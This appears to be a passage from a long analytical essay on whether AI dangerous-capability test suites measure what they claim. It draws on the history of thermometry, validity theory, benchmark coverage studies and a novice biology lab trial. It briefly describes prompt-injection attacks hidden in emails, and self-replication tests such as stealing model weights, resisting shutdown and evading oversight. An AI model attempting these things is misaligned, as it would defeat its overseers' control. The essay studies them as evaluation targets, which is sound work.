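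Thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the freezing and boiling of water. But they needed a reliable thermometer to confirm that water always boils at the same temperature. The boiling point was less steady than they had hoped, partly because water can heat past it without boiling.

Fixed points also left the scale between them open. To read a temperature from a column of mercury, one has to know how mercury expands as it warms, and to find that out one has to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It had practical consequences, because thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. The NYU notes reproduce these readings from his book, in degrees Celsius:

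| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers calibrated them at those points. In between, the water thermometer can read more than 20 degrees lower than the mercury one. Two capability tests could likewise give matching results for very weak and very strong models but different results for models near a threshold.

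In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer by mixing water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should reach 50 when mixed, so he looked for the thermometer that read closest to that, and mercury did best. But his method assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and later theorists disputed this.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another when they measured the same thing. Air thermometers passed this test better than their rivals. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, an account of Chang's book, such agreement is a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Regnault had no final proof, since someone could always vary the instruments in a new way, so he had to judge when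 the agreement was good enough. The NYU notes add that he never established that air expands evenly with temperature, and that his comparisons went up to only about 340°C.

Chang calls this gradual improvement epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They first judged thermometers by whether the readings matched what felt hot or cold, and later trusted the thermometer when it contradicted what they felt. The corrections gave scientists good reasons to reject water thermometers, but they could still have chosen a number other than 100 for the boiling point.

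Agreement between standards can also be weak evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. Chang judged that each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. That agreement was still some evidence, because the methods relied on different physical effects and could go wrong in different ways. Agreement among biology benchmarks is weaker evidence when one supplier made most of them, as SecureBio did for Reflection AI's suite.

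### Capabilities that are not one quantity

AI testers can also use imperfect tests to build better ones, but they can't assume, as Regnault could, that they are measuring a single quantity. If two of his thermometers disagreed about the temperature of a well-stirred bath, at least one was wrong. A model may have no single level of biological capability, so two tests that rank models differently may both be correct.

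Suppose model P succeeds at 80 per cent of troubleshooting tasks and 30 per cent of planning tasks, and model R succeeds at 50 per cent of each. P averages 55 per cent and R averages 50. If an attacker needs help with both tasks, and success at one is independent of success at the other, P succeeds at both 24 per cent of the time and R 25 per cent. An attacker who can already plan would do much better with P. The right way to combine the scores depends on the threat model, so no single ranking is right for every attacker.

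*On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a LessWrong discussion of Chang's book, considers what would happen if a temperature scale that worked on one substance failed on another. People would then have to rethink the idea of temperature. Similarly, if biology tests keep ranking models differently, testers may have to stop treating "biological capability" as one quantity and report separate skills.

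Publishing a benchmark can also change what it measures, because a developer can then train a model on similar questions. Publishing water's boiling point doesn't change how water boils. Testers also have less time to make corrections than scientists had with thermometers. About 150 years passed between Halley's complaint and Regnault's experiments, whereas two models already had full marks on ABC-Bench's robot task in the paper that described the full benchmark.

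Biology also lacks a good real-world result to check test scores against, because nobody can ask a novice to make a real weapon and see whether it works. Cyber testers have a better one, since OpenAI could compare GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores with working attacks on a real browser.

### How a well-chosen suite can be incomplete

Even without a way to check a suite fully against its target, developers can choose it well. It may still miss something important, for three reasons:

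1. Developers choose the suite for reasons tied to the target.
2. Those reasons leave more than one suite open.
3. A suite that tests only part of the target can satisfy them.

If the first premise is true of a suite, its developers had reasons for choosing it, and the target constrained their choice. If the second is true, they could have chosen differently, so agreement on the suite can be a convention. If the third is also true, the suite can be incomplete even though they had good reasons for it. The argument shows only that this can happen, and evidence is needed to establish whether a particular suite has a gap.

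The first premise allows some reasons to come from outside the target. Liu and colleagues wanted ABC-Bench to run quickly, but they also required it to measure skills relevant to serious biological harm, which rules out many fast tests. The second premise is easy to support. OpenAI uses both SecureBio's virology questions and Gryphon Scientific's questions on tacit knowledge, and a developer looking for a test of practical laboratory knowledge could reasonably start with either.

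The third premise depends on the difference between justifying each test and covering every necessary skill. Developers usually justify a test by arguing that it measures a skill an attacker needs. They can do this for every test in a suite and still leave other necessary skills untested. Good reasons for choosing a suite might also include full coverage, and Liu and colleagues want biology tests, taken together, to match the steps on a path to harm. But test makers can match only the steps they know about and can safely test.

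Poincaré imagines a solar system in which every planet moves in a perfect circle and all the orbits lie in the same plane. Its astronomers would conclude that a planet's position determines its velocity. All their observations would support this law, so they would have good reason to adopt it. They would discover their mistake only after a massive body passed through the system and left the planets on elliptical orbits. Experts who build an evaluation suite around the known routes to a weapon could be surprised in the same way by a new route.

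An incomplete suite can still be enough to rule out a danger. Suppose every route to a weapon includes one step that attackers can't complete without the model's help. If the model can't help with that step, it can't get them to a weapon, however good it is at everything else. But it is hard to know that no route avoids the step.

### Whether the suite defines the capability

The physicist P. W. Bridgman would have objected to the idea that a suite can miss part of a capability. He thought we don't understand a concept unless we know how to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his 1927 claim that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". A Lancaster University account of his influence gives a famous example from psychology, Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as what an intelligence test measures.

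Applied to AI, this view undermines the third premise. If "virology capability" means success on the agreed virology tests, then the tests can't leave any of it out. The first premise becomes empty too, because there is no capability apart from the tests that could be a reason to choose one test over another.

The view has some appeal when safety frameworks depend on words such as "meaningful" that nobody has defined precisely. Poincaré, too, thought it more important to know how to measure force than to know what force is. He pointed out that a scientist who had never felt hot or cold could still read a thermometer and build the whole theory of heat.

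Taken literally, though, the view implies that there are far too many capabilities. OpenAI's written version of ProtocolQA and Meta's multiple-choice version would measure different abilities, just as mercury and alcohol thermometers would measure different temperatures. Nobody could then say that one version tests the same ability better than the other.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that allows such comparisons. Roughly, a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model "tries" in their sense if its output is best explained as directed at the task. They don't assume that models have intentions. Testers can check whether a model is trying by varying the question. Its answer should change when they change a detail that affects the right answer, but not when they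 only reword the question.

Their main example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin might get every vase right without being able to detect forgeries in general. He might have memorised the labels for these vases, or he might be sorting by condition in a batch where the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. He might also have the ability and fail because the lighting is poor. A model can likewise do well because it has memorised the answers, or badly because the testers used a poor prompt.

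Harding and Sharadin conclude that a benchmark can be evidence of a capability but cannot define it. A benchmark fixes one way of assessing an ability, which always leaves a gap between what it measures and what people care about when they use the model. Most capabilities have no benchmark at all, yet people can still reasonably judge whether a model has them. Harding and Sharadin suggest that some capabilities may never suit a fixed benchmark, such as the synthesis of new pathogens, where it could be dangerous or unethical even to train a model that might have the ability.

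Harding and Sharadin's definition also explains why Liu and colleagues were right to leave refusals out of ABC-Bench's averages. A model that refuses a question hasn't tried to answer it, so the refusal is not evidence that it lacks the ability. But Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries to answer only a few questions.

The definition applies only after someone has decided what counts as success at the task, so people who test for dangerous capabilities still have to defend that decision. Harding and Sharadin also leave for another paper the question of what people can do with a model's help, which is what most biology thresholds are about.

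Those thresholds are another reason to reject the operationalist's view. If a novice grew a dangerous virus with the help of a model that had failed every virology test, OpenAI could hardly claim that the model lacked the capability, because its High threshold concerns the help a model gives a person.

### Whether a valid measure leaves any choice

A realist would agree that a capability exists apart from the tests, but would see this as a problem for the second premise. If a capability is a real property of a model, a test either measures it correctly or does not. On this view, developers should find the valid test and use it, with nothing left to settle by convention. In the NYU notes, the equivalent argument about temperature is that it really exists and only one thermometer can be correct.

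The two panels show why this claim is too strong. Both can be valid, since they estimate the same ability with the same margin of error, but developers still have to settle on one if they want comparable scores. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers can both be accurate, but a hospital is still better off using only one. The realist also has no quick way to find the correct test, just as De Luc and Regnault could not have checked a thermometer against temperature itself, even if only one had been right.

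The realist is right that the choice should narrow as evidence improves. If trials showed that one test predicted novices' success in the laboratory much better than another, developers would have little excuse for keeping the worse test. Eventually they might only have to choose between panels of equally good questions.

Even with better measurement, people would have to choose the pass mark. If a perfect test showed that a model raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, they would still have to decide whether that was "meaningful" help. They could give reasons, such as the number of people at risk and the model's value to honest users, and still reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

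Nobody can consistently use both the realist's and the operationalist's objections. If the capability exists apart from the tests, as the realist believes, the tests can miss part of it.

### Whose reasons they are

A third objection is that developers' reasons may reflect their own interests more than the target. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them and benefit from their adoption. It describes benchmarks as "coordination devices" that organise labour, attention, prestige and investment. Choices that look technical, such as which metric to use, can be value judgements about what counts as progress.

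Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that serious injustice can come from many people following normal and apparently harmless practices. They think that no single company created the race for high benchmark scores, and that most researchers mean well. But they consider the resulting injustice avoidable, because the most powerful companies could change the system and have not.

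One of their examples is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems made by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and the two organisations did not disclose this until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly by citing the model's FrontierMath score. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

This history is a good reason to check FrontierMath carefully, but it does not show that the problems are bad tests of mathematics. Likewise, a question about why a cell culture died tests a relevant skill no matter who paid for it. Even if a developer's interests explain why it chose a test, outsiders still have to ask whether the test measures the intended capability.

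Most of Branford and Kraft's examples also involve tests on which companies want high scores, whereas a developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test. Powerful companies would then be tempted to favour tests that miss the dangers whose discovery would cost them most. This makes the third premise more troubling, because the gaps in a suite might follow the commercial interests of the companies that chose it.

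Branford and Kraft have stronger evidence against taking the first premise for granted. They cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. The review covered language-model benchmarks in general, so it doesn't show how common these faults are in dangerous-capability tests. But it means that wide use is a poor guide to whether a test had good reasons behind it.

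Branford and Kraft accept that science will always need some shared standards. They want people with conflicting perspectives to test those standards, and they suspect that the field needs outside help to see its blind spots. Secrecy makes this harder for biology suites, but much of the specification could still be public. Outside virologists, biosecurity experts and smaller developers could then argue about which skills a suite should test without seeing any of the questions.

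## What it means for a suite to omit part of its target

Psychologists who design exams have long studied tests that cover too little. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called this problem construct under-representation, in which a test "is too narrow and fails to include important dimensions or facets of the construct". The construct is the ability or trait the tester wants to measure, which in capability testing is the target.

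OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication, which Stelling and colleagues quote, covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to keep itself running and grow, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. A suite that tested only copying would under-represent this target. Its scores could still accurately measure copying, but reading them as scores for the whole ability would be a mistake, because they wouldn't show whether a model could keep running against its owners' wishes. For this reason, Messick treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself.

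### Four other faults

A score can also mislead because it reflects something besides the target. Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance, and it can raise or lower scores. A history exam full of difficult prose understates how much history poor readers know. The biologists who lost marks on ABC-Bench through programming errors had the same problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives an example of inflated scores, citing a study in which an AI agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks.

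Noise is chance variation, such as which questions happen to end up on a panel. Contamination happens when a model has seen the test questions during training. Messick would probably have counted it as a kind of irrelevant easiness, since one of his examples is a musician asked to sight-read a piece they have already practised. Weak elicitation means the model could have done better if the testers had tried harder.

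| Fault | Effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Can be accurate for the skills tested | New kinds of task |
| Something extra | Too high or too low | A different format or scoring rule |
| Noise | Too high or too low, by chance | More questions or more runs |
| Contamination | Too high | Questions the model has not seen |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Better prompts, tools or further training |

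As with the virology panels, adding more questions of the same kind reduces noise but doesn't measure what the suite omits, and the narrower margin of error may make people trust the score too much. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the standard distinction between reliability and validity to Anthropic's first safety framework. The framework would be reliable if different evaluators put the same model at the same safety level, and valid if that level reflected the real risk. Evaluators who all use the same incomplete suite can agree on a level that misrepresents the risk.

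In a dangerous-capability test, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, while weak elicitation makes it look safer. Omitting a skill from the suite can do either. A high score exaggerates the danger if the model lacks the omitted skill, and the score won't reflect the added danger if the model has recently gained it.

### Declared, forced and unnoticed omissions

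Some test makers say what they have left out, as Liu and colleagues did for ABC-Bench, but too few do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 72 (34 per cent) came with an explicit statement of the risks they did not cover. Even a clear statement does little good if a developer's system card later gives the score without it.

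Other omissions are forced, because a task is too dangerous, costs too much or needs facilities that the testers don't have. Google DeepMind, for example, skipped two RE-Bench tasks for this kind of reason. Testers should still declare forced omissions so that readers can allow for them.

Unnoticed omissions are the hardest to deal with because nobody knows to allow for them. Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks by how well people understood the risks they tested. Of these, 170 tested a familiar risk with a fixed way of triggering it. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of familiar risks, for instance by automatically varying the prompts. Five covered problems that machine-learning researchers had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, such as a model's loss of accuracy on data unlike its training data. Only two could turn up risks nobody had foreseen.

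Many of these benchmarks concern bias, offensive language or jailbreaks, so the proportions may differ for tests of dangerous capabilities. But the group of five suggests that researchers in one field can miss an omission that researchers in another know about.

An omission can also come from how the target is defined, before anyone writes a question. Anthropic's first framework defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by "an AI model". Kasirzadeh pointed out that several models, each below the danger threshold, might together exceed it. Testers who follow such a definition will examine models one at a time, and better tests of each model will not measure this combined risk.

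### Four kinds of validity

Testers look for faults like these by collecting several kinds of evidence. Four are especially useful here, and a suite could fail a check on any of them:

- Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole target. Virologists could list the stages at which laboratory projects usually fail and compare the list with the questions. A suite with no questions about one of those stages would fail.
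- Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict what happens outside the test. Testers could give novices models with different scores and ask them to carry out a harmless laboratory project. The suite would fail if novices with the high-scoring models did no better than the rest.
- Convergent validity requires different tests of the same ability to give similar results. Two tests of virology troubleshooting would fail if they ranked the same 20 models in unrelated orders.
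- Discriminant validity requires a test to distinguish its target from other abilities. A virology test would fail if it ranked models exactly as a general mathematics exam did, because it might then be measuring only how good the models were overall.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) give a real example of poor convergence in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They ran twelve models on two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. A developer could report either result as its model's resistance to prompt injection. These tests measure how models behave rather than how dangerous their abilities are, but two capability tests with the same label could differ just as much.

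Messick saw all such evidence as contributing to a single judgement, which he called construct validity. No one kind of evidence is sufficient or always necessary. When testers can't compare scores with a real outcome, he wanted them to rely more on the other evidence and argue compellingly that it justifies their conclusion. Biology testers usually can't make that comparison.

### An example with five steps

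Suppose an attacker has to complete five steps, A to E, and a model succeeds at each in 50 per cent of attempts. If the steps are independent, the model completes all five about 3.1 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Suppose also that a suite tests only steps A, B and C.

A new model then succeeds at each of the three tested steps in 90 per cent of attempts. The suite's average score rises from 50 to 90 per cent, but the chance of completing the path depends just as much on D and E:

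| Success at each tested step | Success at each untested step | Success at all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 59% |

In the first row, the new model is less likely to complete the path than the old one, despite its much better score. In the last row, it is about 19 times as likely to complete it. The suite's results cannot show which row describes the new model.

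The same gap weakens the argument that a new model is safe because it scores no higher than an older one already judged safe. If the older model is in the first row and the new one is in the last, they have the same score, but the new model is 81 times as likely to succeed.

Low scores are more informative. If a model succeeded at each tested step only 10 per cent of the time, it would complete the path at most once in 1,000 attempts, even if it never failed at D or E.

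All these figures assume that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another, but in real projects it may. If the model could complete every step in half of all projects and none in the rest, it would still succeed at each step half the time, but it would complete the whole path 50 per cent of the time instead of 3.1 per cent. Conversely, a small error at step A might pass that step's test and then ruin step D, which would make the whole path harder than the separate scores suggest.

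The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. If an attacker could recognise a failure and try each step up to three times, with the same 50 per cent chance each time, the chance of passing each step would rise to 87.5 per cent, and the chance of completing all five would rise to about 51 per cent.

Some of the dangers developers worry about have this structure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model could escape human control only by using several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. The report also gives UK AISI's 2025 results for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on tasks relevant to self-replication. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks varied more. A suite that tested only their ability to obtain computing power would have made them look much closer to self-replication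 than they were.

### What common public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) counted how many questions in six well-known benchmarks matched the European Union's Code of Practice, which lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that could contribute to large-scale risks. The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, chose five benchmarks that these companies used, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contained 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

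Researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand and used it to compare three language models as classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 against the human labels for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. They then used it to classify all 194,955 questions.

It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automated AI research. It found only five about autonomy, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 about cyber attack. By contrast, it labelled more than 100,000 as relevant to a model's tendency to make things up.

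The validation sample was too small to show how well the classifier recognised rare subjects. With 17 weapons questions among almost 195,000, a sample of 597 would probably have contained none. Gemini could have missed a few relevant questions, but the overall result is believable because the benchmarks were made for other purposes. One tests common sense, another tests social bias, and MMLU's questions come from academic and professional exams.

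The finding has limited implications for dangerous-capability suites because Prandi and colleagues sampled common public benchmarks, not the private tests that developers use to judge danger. They list SecureBio's test, which OpenAI and Anthropic both ran, among those in use, but left it out of the six benchmarks they sampled. They argue that confidential testing can't replace public evidence because outsiders have no standard way to check it. This is a fair complaint about accountability, but it doesn't show that developers failed to test for these dangers.

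All three subjects with no questions in the 2025 corpus have tests elsewhere. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave, published between April 2023 and March 2026, and six of them deal with autonomy and control. RepliBench has 86 tasks related to self-replication, such as stealing a model's weights and setting up a copy on other computers, and AgentMisalignment includes attempts to avoid oversight. Their catalogue leaves out tests that measure only ability, so it doesn't include RE-Bench or MLE-Bench, which some developers use to test for automated AI research.

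A suite can include tests on a subject and still leave parts of it unmeasured. All six autonomy benchmarks run in sandboxes, closed environments that may differ from the places where people use agents. Seven of the 40 benchmarks deal with an agent's memory, but none tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it condenses its earlier work to save space. Li and colleagues note that agents have already lost safety instructions this way in real use. They also found that nobody had checked any of the 40 benchmarks against data on real-world incidents.

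Test makers may also lack an agreed list to check their coverage against. *PropensityBench* (2025) covers self-proliferation among other dangers. The field had no established list of the relevant abilities, so the researchers had to draw up their own list of seven, inspired by how living things survive and reproduce. The list may be sensible, but it could easily omit a danger peculiar to software.

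### Comparing benchmarks with one another

A coverage count shows what questions are about, but a model may answer them using some other ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for this problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal, then calculated how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because the models' answers had formatting problems, which left 48.

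If the labels were accurate, benchmarks with the same label should rank models similarly, and benchmarks with different labels should agree less. But among safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs with the same label produced almost unrelated or even opposite rankings. The capability benchmarks agreed well within each label, but often agreed too closely across labels. For example, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with one another.

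Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, also tended to rank models similarly, whatever their subject. In a statistical model that included both factors, format had about twice the effect of subject.

The BBQ benchmark asks models about ambiguous social situations. In a typical question, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model has to say which one is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias.

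This result also affects the Bench-2-CoP count, which made bias look like one of the best-covered subjects. BBQ supplied about 96 per cent of the bias questions, and its usual score may largely reflect reasoning. If so, a suite can have thousands of questions with the right label and still omit part of its target.

Low agreement between tests is not always a fault. Desai and colleagues note that a concept such as refusal may have several distinct parts, so two good tests of different parts could rank models differently. They also did not control for general ability, which could explain much of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge.

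For practical reasons, the study excluded benchmarks that needed human markers, had no public data or involved more than one exchange with the model. Those rules would exclude the largely private Virology Capabilities Test and the multi-step challenges of Cybench. The method could be used on such tests, but the results so far don't directly cover them.

### Estimating the abilities behind the scores

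Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so it is hard to tell whether two tests measure the same specific skill or whether scores on both just rise with model size. Kearns (2025) tried to separate the two in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

Social scientists often use factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply these to language models, the main "ability" they find can be little more than a stand-in for size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size but don't allow for errors in the tests. Kearns combined the two approaches in what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size affects a model's hidden abilities and those abilities determine its scores, with some allowance for error.

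He tried all three methods on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. His model fitted the data better than the factor model once he accounted for its complexity, and it no longer produced one dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than the scaling-law model did.

Developers could use a method like this to see whether a biology suite measures anything beyond general ability, but it would be less useful for finding what the suite omits. Kearns suggests that many imperfect tests of mathematics should together give a better estimate than any one of them, because their errors tend to average out. That works when the tests have different faults. If every biology test leaves out large-scale production, the average leaves it out too, and no statistical method can recover an ability that had no effect on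 any of the scores.

### Putting separate results together

Developers might try to fill a gap by adding a result from another study. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why two sound results may not support the conclusion people draw by combining them. The first study has to establish exactly what the second one assumes.

Suppose one study shows that a new model answers written virology questions well, and another shows that novices using an older model can complete a harmless laboratory procedure. Although both studies are about virology, together they don't show that novices using the new model could complete a dangerous procedure. Neither study tested the new model with novices, and neither used a dangerous procedure.

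Reynolds proposes an audit that compares studies on five points: the system examined, the people or cases covered, the conditions, the outcome measured and the time period. If two studies differ on any of these, someone has to supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter. The studies may still support the same narrower claim independently, or one may make the other unnecessary.

Reynolds's main case is legal research. Sellers advertised AI tools as free of invented answers because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation by other researchers found invented material in the answers to more than 17 per cent of queries. Reynolds then works through hypothetical test results for such a tool, which support one conclusion a law firm might want to draw, contradict another and leave a third open. The paper is a conceptual argument, so it doesn't show how often developers make this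 mistake.

Reynolds also warns that an average can discard information needed later. In the five-step example, a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time at each of the three tested steps completes all three about 22 per cent of the time. A model with success rates of 100, 70 and 10 per cent has the same average but completes all three only 7 per cent of the time. If a developer publishes only the average, outsiders cannot tell the two models apart, even if they later get good evidence about the missing steps.

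### Finding an omission from inside and outside

A developer can look for some omissions without running any new kind of test. Anyone with a specification of the target can compare it with the suite's questions and see which skills have none. If two tests of the same skill disagree, one may cover something the other leaves out.

These checks all depend on what the test makers already thought to include, and more questions of the same type won't change that. Reynolds makes this point with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations can fit two theories that predict different things about the next case. A high score on legal questions could mean that a model is good at legal reasoning or that it recognises patterns in familiar questions. To separate these explanations, testers need a task on which the two explanations predict different results.

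Testers need evidence from outside the suite to find a step missing from the specification. They could ask people who didn't help write the specification, ideally from another field, to make their own list of necessary skills. Yu and colleagues also recommend open-ended searches, including red-teaming by outsiders and tests in which several models interact. Laboratory trials and real-world incidents can reveal skills that nobody listed.

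A trial of the whole task can also show how much an omission matters. Suppose testers believe the three tested steps make up the whole task, and the model succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time. They would expect people using the model to complete a harmless version in about 73 per cent of attempts. If people succeed in only 18 per cent, either the steps affect one another or something is missing. If the steps are independent, the missing part has a success rate of about 25 per cent. The overall result can't identify the missing part, but testers may find it by recording where each attempt failed.

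## What chemical and biological suites leave unmeasured

Developers' biology thresholds concern what a person could achieve with a model's help, but most of the common tests score only what the model writes. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon".

| Kind of test | What the model does | What the score leaves open |
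|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge, such as WMDP | Picks the right answer to a factual question | Whether a person could put the fact to use |
| Troubleshooting, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Recognises true statements about a failed experiment | Whether a novice could describe the failure and act on the advice |
| Protocol questions, such as ProtocolQA | Finds a mistake in written instructions | Whether a person could carry out the corrected version |
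| Computer-based design, such as ABC-Bench | Writes code or designs DNA | Whether a novice could turn the design into a physical result |

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly saturated the publicly described benchmarks, including some meant to test practical laboratory skill. These benchmarks omit many real-world complications, so it is hard to know what the high scores mean for risk.

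There is even less evidence for chemistry. WMDP's chemistry questions and DualChem both score written answers, and the two largest studies of novices published in 2026 used biology tasks.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025 and recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

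The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a modified laboratory virus as the product. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The other two tasks tested pipetting and measuring RNA.

For each task, the participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Nobody could help them, but they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

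Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent).

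People with AI models also got further through tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of those steps.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help may therefore have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their chances, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

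### What the trial could and couldn't detect

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. A separate panel of subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, an effect that most people would call meaningful.

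A larger trial could solve this problem, but it would be very expensive. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without a model and using one makes success 1.42 times as likely, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. That is about 20 times as many participants as Active Site had. Scoring the intermediate steps provides more information from a smaller group, but people can complete more of those steps without producing a virus.

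The participants' records partly explain why the models did not help more. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analysed the transcripts and, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

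Hands-on skill probably mattered too. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Some participants may also have missed help that the models could have given, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

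Better models should give fewer wrong answers, so repeating the trial with newer models could produce very different results if bad advice was the main obstacle. Better answers would help less if the main obstacle was clumsy technique.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that made it easier. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. About half of the participants were also studying or had studied a biological science. Other conditions made the trial harder, since participants had to work alone and couldn't study the subject outside the sessions.

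In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site cautiously says that the main result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect", and calls for continued measurement in laboratories.

The trial is almost certainly the one that the Frontier Model Forum announced in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The Forum said it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices would attempt a multi-step procedure with either AI help or only the internet. Hong and colleagues name both organisations as funders, and their design closely matches the announcement, except that the Forum described a single AI model and the participants could choose among several.

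Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design. The Forum's safety fund had also helped develop the VCT, so this industry body helped pay for both the most widely shared biology test and the best evidence that high scores on such tests may not translate into laboratory success.

### A larger effect on computer-based tasks

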